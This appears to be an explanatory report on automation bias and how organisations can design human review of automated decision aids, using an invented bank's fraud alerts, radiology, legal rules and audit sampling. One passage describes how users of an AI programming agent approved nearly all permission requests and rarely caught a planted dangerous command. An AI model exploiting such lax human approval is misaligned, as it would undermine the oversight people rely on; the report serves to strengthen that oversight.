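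De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions made while a fault caused a tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had not been told which scores were wrong, but they had heard the caller's account, which gave them evidence independent of the tool.

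This workplace evidence is encouraging but has two limits. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and some still gave a reasonable idea of the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not compare similar decisions with and without supervisor approval. Approval may have weeded out poor overrides, or it may have discouraged some good ones. The study shows that people can still correct the tool when overrides require approval, but not that the requirement helps.

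Whether reviewers can disagree with an algorithm in practice depends a lot on their supervisors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to disagree.

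### What jurors think of a doctor who disregarded the AI

Doctors may have to justify disagreement to a court years later. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI results slightly more often when they believed the hospital would keep those results on file. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists have reason to be cautious about disagreeing with AI.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same each time, but participants read different accounts of what an AI system had found. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

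| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were clearly harsher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI finding. When the AI had also missed the problem, they were hardly more lenient than when there was no AI. A radiologist therefore gains little legal protection when the AI also misses a cancer, but takes on extra legal risk by dismissing one it flags. In the model, this extra risk raises *D*. If *D* rises from 10 to 14 while *A* stays at 10, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.42.

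The participants judged only missed diseases. They did not judge cases where a patient had an unnecessary scan because the radiologist followed a false alarm, which is the commission error such liability encourages. They also read short written cases and decided alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. Some learned how often the AI was wrong, which made them more lenient towards the radiologist, so a good defence lawyer might reduce the effect.

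An earlier experiment found that following an AI's advice can also protect a doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a patient came to harm after treatment. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment gave the doctor no similar advantage. A doctor who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

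### Laws that discount mere agreement

Data protection law pushes organisations in the opposite direction. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, and the preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise.

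Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who clicks "approve". EU regulators say in their guidelines that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.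 A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore does not necessarily make the decision a human one.

The UK has written a similar test into legislation. Since February 2026, its version of the GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. The same reform made it easier for organisations to make solely automated decisions, except where these involve sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

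British public bodies could face legal challenges on other grounds. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who follows an automated prompt without thinking may unlawfully limit her own discretion, ignore relevant considerations or fail to make adequate inquiries. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

None of these rules specifies how often a reviewer should disagree, and a high rate of agreement is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. An audit cited by EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That may reflect automation bias, but a perfect reviewer would also agree in 95% of cases if the system were right that often. At the invented bank, where only 15% of alerts are right, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 85% of them, and analysts who agreed half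 the time would make many commission errors.

These laws put the burden on the organisation, which decides what to ask of its staff. (Some scholars would go further and regulate institutions instead of relying on individual reviewers.) A bank might make analysts justify every decision in a sentence, with the same risk of stock phrases as in the hospitals. It might also want to show regulators a reasonable number of overrides. Analysts who know this will probably supply them, just as people in Tetlock's experiments moved towards the views of an audience they knew, and those overrides would be no better than agreements made to satisfy a manager.

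### The EU's two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers automation bias. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, and can disregard or reverse that output. It does not require reviewers to justify agreeing or disagreeing with the output.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply in late 2026, but Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK test do. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so Article 14 would probably not cover the invented bank's aid even after the delay.

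The Act puts a burden on agreement for one use, remote identification of people, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, but rejecting a match doesn't require a second person. In the model, this works like requiring a justification for accepting an alert, so it raises the threshold for accepting one.

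In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants erred 28% of the time when the AI was wrong and 6% of the time when it was right. These rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of adding a second reviewer. If they held for cases where the AI claims a match, and two reviewers erred independently, both would confirm a false match about 8% of the time, compared with 28% for a single reviewer. At least one of them would reject a true match about 12% of the time, up from 6%.

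Two reviewers' errors will rarely be independent, because both people see the same photographs and the same AI verdict, and some pairs are hard for everyone. The second person may also rely on the first, and in Skitka's flight simulator study, adding a co-pilot did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who decide at the same time without knowing each other's answers. The second arrangement prevents one reviewer's answer from influencing the other's. The Act requires separate verification, but it does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's decision.

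The rule also does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum authorities where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match by one of these authorities can lead to an arrest.

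## Alert volume, rare errors and the time available per case

A reviewer who intends to check an alert still needs time to do it. Suppose a proper check at the invented bank takes 8 minutes, which matches the earlier figure of $5 a check if an analyst costs $37.50 an hour. Checking all 585 alerts then takes 78 hours. An analyst who has only 20 hours for them can spend about 2 minutes on each.

### The time a justification takes

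Suppose the bank now requires a written justification for every decision, and each takes 3 minutes. Writing them would take more than 29 hours, so the analyst could not finish even if she checked none of the payments. She would probably glance at each payment and paste in a stock sentence.

| | Alerts handled | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check every alert | 585 | 78 |
| Check and justify every alert | 585 | 107 |
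| Check every alert, justify one in ten | 585 | 81 |
| Check as many as fit into 20 hours | 150 | 20 |
| Check and justify as many as fit into 20 hours | 109 | 20 |

When the analyst has 20 hours, requiring justifications results in 41 fewer proper checks. The bank could avoid this loss by asking for justifications in only some cases, but even without any justifications the analyst can check only about a quarter of the alerts.

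The bank could also reduce the number of alerts by making the aid less sensitive. The aid would then miss some of the 90 frauds it now catches, in addition to the 10 it already misses, and nobody looks for fraud in cases without an alert.

On the earlier figures, hiring more analysts would pay for itself. An unchecked alert has a 15% chance of being a $1,000 fraud, so it is cheaper for the bank to block the payment than to approve it. If the analyst checked 150 alerts at random and blocked the other 435 unread, she would block about 368 honest customers, which at $50 each would cost about $18,400. Checking those 435 alerts would take 58 more hours and cost about $2,200. Checks are imperfect in practice, but the gap between these costs is wide enough to allow for that. A bank might still not hire anyone, perhaps because the fraud department pays the salaries while customers bear much of the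 cost of the blocks.

### Learning to dismiss alerts

When most alerts are wrong, people learn to dismiss them, which is the opposite of automation bias. An analyst who dismissed all 585 alerts without reading them would be right 85% of the time but would let through every fraud the aid had found.

Hospital staff override most drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

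Override rates can be high even when clinicians read the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception. The first review describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would have overridden 92% of them. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians then accepted more of them. They may have been paying closer attention, or the remaining alerts may have been better.

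*Alert fatigue* is the usual name for a decline in people's response to alerts as they receive more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this happens because clinicians have too much information to sort through or because they get used to alerts they see repeatedly. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and over 300,000 drug alerts.

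The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over time.

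This fits the idea that clutter matters more than familiarity, but low acceptance could also be partly a cause of the high number of reminders. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a flu vaccine, the patient still needs the vaccine and the software may show the reminder again at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more of them, and more repeats. Ancker and her co-authors also mention a study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall over time, from about 50% at first to about 35% after 36 weeks.

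### Approving by habit

When a system is nearly always right, reviewers easily get into the habit of approving its output without reading it. An analyst at the bank who spends 8 minutes on each alert finds a fraud about every 52 minutes. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each request took a minute to check, a reviewer would work nearly 17 hours, on average, to find each dangerous one.

Programmers who use AI agents face this problem many times a day. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users' permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were not agreeing to everything, though a user may reject a plan only to improve it. Most of the commands probably deserved approval anyway.

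Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and during each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being evaluated. This is some evidence that a general expectation of being evaluated does not get people to read what they approve. Likewise, in Skitka's flight simulator, people who expected to justify their speed or their tracking made as many errors as people who did not expect to justify anything.

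The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If fast clickers got through more requests before the dangerous one appeared, part of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than how long they had worked. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

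Nearly half of users had already written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. An organisation that asks for too many approvals may therefore end up with fewer real checks than one that asks for only a few.

Relying on a system may also make people worse at noticing its mistakes later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time. When it then gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. Spatola argues that productivity targets add to the problem by discouraging people from questioning the system.

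### Why searchers miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed this effect among radiologists in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the service's workload. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 test cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

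| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly referred | 20% | 27% |

The difference in wrong referrals was not statistically significant. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work. All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of these, so those seven were visible to trained readers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. No real patient depended on the laboratory readings, so radiologists may have felt freer to refer doubtful cases there, knowing that nobody would need further tests. Evans and her co-authors reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Their result also matches laboratory studies that changed only how common the targets were.

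*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not consistently change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that the average may be somewhat exaggerated.

Demanding more evidence for rare events is often sensible, for the same reason that an alert at the bank is probably false even though the aid is good. It becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. A good aid can make this problem worse, because fraud is about ten times rarer among the payments it leaves unflagged than among all the bank's payments. An analyst who checks the unflagged payments may open fewer records, as the Berlin students did when their aid raised no alert,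 and may also need stronger evidence before calling a payment fraudulent.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which reminds people how rare the targets are. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who got instant feedback were better at resisting wrong chatbot answers, but wrong answers were common there. Someone searching unflagged payments could make more omission errors with the same feedback.

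### Planting test cases

Because real threats are rare, airport software adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button if they see something suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was planted. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many planted images must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

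Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who found more of these images were more likely to pass the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

Buser and her co-authors found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough to divide screeners roughly into better and worse performers. Decisions about an individual, such as whether to send a screener for retraining, required considerably more. If the bank planted frauds in 3% of its queue, an analyst would meet about 18 in every 585 alerts and would need almost six such batches to reach 100. Checking 100 planted cases properly would take over 13 hours, or two thirds of the analyst's 20-hour allowance.

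The airport's average score rose over the four years, but this does not show that planted cases also make people better at finding real targets, because screeners may have come to recognise the planted images. Some of these images also look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method.

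*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Students searched for a letter among similar ones, and the target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When 50 extra displays that always contained the target were mixed in with 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

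The benefit depended on which letter the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they became no better at finding the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often and did not search more of the display overall, which may explain the result. A bank that planted only stolen-card frauds might therefore get better at catching those, but not at catching a new scam in which customers send the money themselves.

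Rare types of fraud may need this help most. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The time reviewers spend on planted cases could also be used for other work, such as a second review of real cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared these two uses at the same workload. In the first arrangement, two people searched every image for a target that appeared in 4% of them. In the second, one person searched each image and the time saved went to planted cases, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%. With planted cases, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw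 no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with a target from those without, and did not recommend a clinical trial. Each of their two experiments had only 14 searchers, who looked for letters in one and blurred discs in the other, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

More false alarms might be acceptable at the bank, where a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block. But the additional targets have to continue, because Chen and Howe note that people return to their old habits within a few dozen cases after a short burst of frequent targets.

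Watching people does not seem to remove the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Becker and his co-authors cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets as wide as before. Being filmed is different from having to explain a decision, but this experiment is the nearest thing to a test of whether accountability reduces the effect. They also report that making people wait before answering did not remove it.

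### Accountability when time is short

Time pressure and accountability may have opposite effects on judgement. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* that people under time pressure settle on a judgement sooner and become less aware of alternatives, while people who fear evaluation keep those alternatives in mind. An analyst who has 2 minutes per alert and expects an audit is under both pressures.

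Auditors often work under both time pressure and accountability. Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, examined how the two affected auditors' use of irrelevant facts. Moderate time pressure improved their judgements because they paid less attention to those facts. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, likewise notes that high time pressure reduces the influence of irrelevant facts, known as the dilution effect. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that accountability made no difference to this effect in the early audit experiments.

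This differs from Tetlock and Boettger's finding that irrelevant facts distorted students' judgements more when the students expected an interview. Auditors may know better than students which facts matter. They may also already feel so accountable, like the airline pilots, that an announcement adds little.

A little time pressure could help an analyst whose screen is full of useless details by making her skip them, but with more pressure she would have to skip useful ones too. Choo (1995) found that auditors' judgement improved as pressure rose from low to moderate but got worse when it rose further. Two minutes for an 8-minute check is probably severe time pressure.

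People under such pressure may also report work they have not done. Pietsch and Messier (2017) describe time pressure as one of the main causes of premature sign-off, in which auditors record a step as complete without finishing it, and of failures to test every item in a sample. This happens even though auditors expect others to review their files. An auditor who is short of time has good reason to skip a check, because a missed deadline is certain to be noticed and a skipped check may never be. The bank's analyst could similarly write "payment history reviewed" on a payment whose history she never opened.

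Attention can also fade quickly when work is intense. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer planted images after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline became steeper as the shift went on. Short turns at the screen may help, and the screeners in the four-year study changed position about every 20 minutes. Expecting an audit cannot restore the attention of a reviewer who has been reading alerts for three hours.

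### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all accountability experiments last about an hour. The review by Aleksovska and colleagues includes a few field experiments, such as one on police intervention in riots, but these are exceptions. Nobody appears to have followed reviewers for weeks to see whether an announced audit keeps reducing automation bias.

The closest evidence comes from the antibiotics trial, where the justification rule was still working after 18 months. But the software prompted those doctors each time they placed an order that required a justification, while an analyst who is told about audits only once gets no such reminder.

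The airport records cover an even longer period. Screeners knew they were being monitored, and their scores did not decline over four years. But every screener was monitored, so there was no unmonitored group for comparison, and familiarity with the images could have hidden a loss of vigilance. The screeners were also tested many times a month and got each result immediately.

In all the longer studies, then, something kept reminding people that their decisions counted. The expectation of having to explain a decision probably weakens if nobody ever asks. An analyst who still has 585 alerts to clear and has gone three months without a question from the auditor would reasonably conclude that he isn't going to ask.

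## Designing the review step

A bank could combine these findings into one review procedure, but nobody has tested such a procedure as a whole. The table shows how much support each part has. *Tested* means experimenters tried the part with people who had an automated aid. *Inferred* means the support comes from tasks without an aid or from evidence about why people make errors. *Untested* means the part is only a reasonable guess.

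| Part of the procedure | Status | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell analysts beforehand that they may have to explain their decisions | Tested, mixed results | Students made fewer errors, but airline pilots did not significantly improve |
| Record a judgement before the alert appears | Tested, mixed results | Agreement with wrong advice fell in some experiments and rose in others |
| Show only records that help to tell fraud from honest payments | Inferred | Irrelevant facts misled accountable students more than other students |
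| Make the analyst write down what a record contains | Inferred | Some people open the right record without taking it in |
| Ask about blocks and approvals at the same rate | Inferred | People lean towards whichever decision they don't have to defend |
| Choose a questioner whose preferences analysts do not know | Inferred | People move towards the known views of an audience |
| Ask how the analyst decided, not how the payment turned out | Inferred | This kind of accountability did better in most experiments |
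| Require a full justification in a random tenth of cases | Untested | It leaves more time for checking |

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a bank's automated system flags a $1,400 rent payment. The customer has paid the same landlord the same amount every month for two years, but this time the order came from a new phone at 1 a.m.

Earlier in the week, the analyst's manager told the team that someone from another department would ask them to explain some of their decisions. The manager talked about accuracy and did not mention speed, since having to justify speed had not reduced errors in the flight simulator. The review then goes like this:

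1. The analyst sees the amount, the phone, the customer's earlier payments to this account, the age of the account and any fraud reports about it. The software hides the risk score and the aid's reasons.
2. She chooses "block" or "approve" and writes down one fact from the records that supports her choice, such as "same account number as the last 24 payments".
3. The software saves her answer and then shows her the score and the aid's reasons.
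4. She confirms or changes her decision and gives a short reason in either case.
5. The software stores both answers, the time she took, and a copy of the records as they looked when she decided.
6. In one case out of ten, chosen at random, it then asks her for a full justification.

The reviewer knows from the start that the aid probably flagged this payment, unless the bank mixes unflagged payments into the queue. The procedure still prevents the score and the aid's explanation of what is suspicious from influencing her first answer.

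The new phone belongs on the first screen because it is a sign that a thief may have taken over the account. The hour may not be a useful sign, so the bank can check its closed cases to see whether payments at one in the morning are more often fraudulent, and leave the hour out if they are not.

Reading the payment history counts as verification even if the aid used the same history, because the aid may have misread it or given it too little weight. A phone call to the customer provides stronger evidence because the aid had no access to what the customer says, but calling takes longer. The bank could reserve calls for payments where the records conflict.

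### A poor justification and a good one

An analyst in a hurry might write this:

> Reviewed customer history. Regular rent payment, appears legitimate.

She is right to approve the payment, but her note would fit hundreds of others. It would also fit a common scam in which someone posing as the landlord sends the tenant a new account number. An auditor could not tell from the note whether she had compared the numbers.

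A better justification would be:

> Approve. The account number and the amount match all 24 earlier payments. The new phone could mean that a thief has taken over the account, but a thief would gain nothing by paying this landlord. I would have blocked the payment if the account number had changed.

The auditor can check the first fact against the stored copy of the records. The analyst has also addressed the best evidence against her decision and named a fact that would have changed it. To name that fact, she has to think about how she could be wrong, which accountability seems to make people do when it works.

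Blocks need the same treatment. "High risk score, new device" only repeats what the aid showed her. "The account number differs from the earlier payments, and the bank opened the new account last week" would be a valid reason even without the aid.

An analyst can argue fluently for a wrong decision or honestly misremember what she saw, as the airline pilots did, so the auditor should always check her justification against the stored records.

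### Which cases to justify, and to whom

An analyst can review 150 alerts in 20 hours if she writes nothing. If she writes short reasons for every alert (half a minute each) and a full justification for every tenth (3 minutes each), she can review about 136 in the same time.

The software should pick which cases need a written justification only after the analyst has made her final decision. If she knew earlier, she could take care only with those cases. The drawback is that she writes the justification after she has committed to a decision, when people tend to defend themselves. But she knew before opening the payment that she might have to justify her decision, and accountability has helped under that condition. The bank could let her change her decision while she writes, and keep a record of the change.

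The bank may also want full justifications for all payments above a certain amount. The burdens stay equal as long as the rule covers both approvals and blocks.

Auditing burdens approvals and blocks equally when analysts are questioned about the same share of each. Suppose analysts approve 485 of the 585 flagged payments and block 100. Randomly selecting one in ten decisions would yield about 49 approvals and 10 blocks. An auditor who instead picked 30 of each would question 30% of the blocks and only 6% of the approvals, so analysts would be about five times as likely to be questioned for blocking a payment as for approving one.

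Choosing the questioner is harder. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a common arrangement with "three lines of defence", in which the business team manages its own risks, a risk and compliance team checks on it, and internal audit reports separately to the board. The head of fraud belongs to the business team, and every analyst knows what she wants. Someone from compliance or internal audit would be better, although analysts may suspect that compliance staff prefer blocks. Rotating the job between departments would make the questioner's preferences harder to guess.

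The questioner could ask what the payment history showed, which fact counted most against the decision, and what would have changed it. It would help if neither the questioner nor the analyst knew yet whether the payment was fraudulent, because a good decision can turn out badly. The bank still needs to know how payments turn out, but it can study this across the whole team instead of confronting an analyst with a single missed fraud.

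None of this will work if disagreeing with the aid harms an analyst's career. One of the oversight principles in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding a system should not harm a person's career in workplaces where managers measure throughput.

### European guidance and the wording of the screen

The EDPS's 2025 guidance supports much of this procedure. It suggests that reviewers decide before they see the system's output if the task is not urgent, partly because comparing the two makes automation bias visible. It also recommends outside audits of how much reviewers rely on the system and whether they see its output too early. A bank may have only seconds to process an instant payment, in which case it would have to hold the payment before anyone could review it this way.

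The guidance differs on justification. It mentions that reviewers might have to explain why they rejected an output, but not that they might have to explain why they accepted one. At the bank, where 85% of alerts are wrong, requiring explanations only for rejections would add work to the decision that is usually right.

EDPS pays more attention than most experimenters to what happens after a mistake. If a reviewer misses a critical alert, it wants the organisation to ask why there were so many alerts before asking why the reviewer failed to act. It describes Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets.

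It also reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. An auditor from inside the bank may also put the bank's interests first. The guidance therefore recommends listening to the people affected. A blocked customer who can easily complain will tell the bank about commission errors that its own staff might excuse.

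The design of the screen may affect how responsible the analyst feels. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves from what their decisions do to others. One of her examples is a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but a doctor who has come to rely on it may feel that the computer made the decision to end life support.

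The argument is plausible, but Cummings supports it mostly by analogy. She cites two studies, neither of which compared two versions of a screen. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight. In interviews for the other study, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

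Still, the bank could make a few changes at almost no cost. It could label the button "Block this customer's rent" instead of "Accept recommendation", and show on the screen that the customer will probably pay late if the payment is blocked. These changes are untested and could make analysts too reluctant to block payments, so the screen should also show what the customer could lose if the payment is fraudulent.

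Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people feel less responsible in groups. EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The flight-simulator experiment gives Cummings some support, because adding a co-pilot made no significant difference, but the pilot and co-pilot were watching the same screen together. If the bank wants a second opinion on very large payments, the second analyst should decide without seeing the first one's answer.

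### Looking for the frauds the aid missed

Even a perfect version of this procedure would miss the 10 frauds the aid did not flag. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

The bank cannot tell from its alerts how many frauds it is missing. If analysts check all 585 alerts and find 90 frauds, the aid may have found 90 of 100 frauds or 90 of 200. The same problem arises with medical screening tests when doctors follow up only the positive results. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) explains that such data can show which of two tests finds more cases, but not what share of all cases either one finds. Cancer registries help fill the gap by recording tumours that appear between screenings. A bank can use customers' fraud reports, although some victims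 never notice or report the loss.

A random audit of unflagged payments covers the rest. Suppose the bank checks 500 of the 9,415. Each missed fraud has a 500/9,415 chance, or about 5.3%, of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.947^10, or 58%, so the audit has only a 42% chance of including any fraud.

| Size of random sample | Chance that it contains a fraud | Time at 8 minutes each |
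|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 67% | 133 hours |
| 2,440 | 95% | 325 hours |

These figures assume that the analyst recognises every fraud she opens, which is optimistic when frauds are so rare.

If the bank checks 500 unflagged payments and finds no fraud, it still cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that the aid missed as many as 54 frauds, which would mean it caught about 62% of all frauds instead of 90%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that, when nothing has been missed, this simple kind of audit is close to the best possible, since another method with the same guarantee could reduce the number of checks only by a constant factor.

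However, the bank does not need the answer at once. If it checks 500 unflagged payments from every batch of 10,000 and the aid keeps missing about ten frauds per batch, the bank has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one missed fraud within six batches.

The bank can also improve its chances of finding missed frauds by looking where they are most likely to be. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged payments scored just below the alert threshold, and seven of the ten missed frauds are among them. The bank could take more of its sample from these payments and weight the results to correct for this. If it checks 250 of the 1,000 and 250 of the other 8,415, each fraud it finds in the first group counts as four in the estimate, and each fraud in the second counts as about 34.

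| How the bank divides 500 checks | Chance of finding a missed fraud | Typical error in the estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42% | 13 |
| 250 near misses, 250 others | 88% | 11 |
| 400 near misses, 100 others | 97% | 16 |

The last row shows a conflict between finding frauds and counting them. With 400 checks on near misses, the bank will almost certainly find at least one fraud, but it learns so little about the other payments that its estimate of the total gets worse. Even the best of these estimates is rough, because there are only ten frauds.

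Targeting also depends on how well the score identifies fraud. If fraudsters invent a scam that the aid scores as ordinary, all ten missed frauds could be among the 8,415 low-scoring payments. An even split would then have only a 26% chance of finding one, which is worse than a random sample. That is a good reason never to stop checking low-scoring payments. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same method for finding harmful posts that platforms missed. It notes that a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

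More refined methods also sample likely errors more often within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested one such method on six datasets and name fraud detection as a possible use. On images of handwritten digits, where the software made about 1% errors, the method's mean squared error was about one ninth that of random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing likely errors without first dividing the cases into groups did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did 1.65 times better. The combined method was not always the best, and it can fail when the score is badly misleading.

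### What to measure

The bank needs figures that distinguish better judgement from a greater willingness to approve or block.

| Measure | How the bank calculates it |
|---|---|
| Commission errors | Share of wrongly flagged payments that analysts block |
| Accuracy when the aid is right | Share of correctly flagged frauds that analysts block |
| Omission errors | Share of unflagged frauds that nobody stops, estimated from audits and customer reports |
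| Time | Minutes per case, including the justification |
| Harmful changes | Share of correct first answers that analysts abandon after seeing the alert |
| Helpful changes | Share of wrong first answers that analysts correct after seeing the alert |

The first two belong together. An analyst who approves everything makes no commission errors and stops no fraud.

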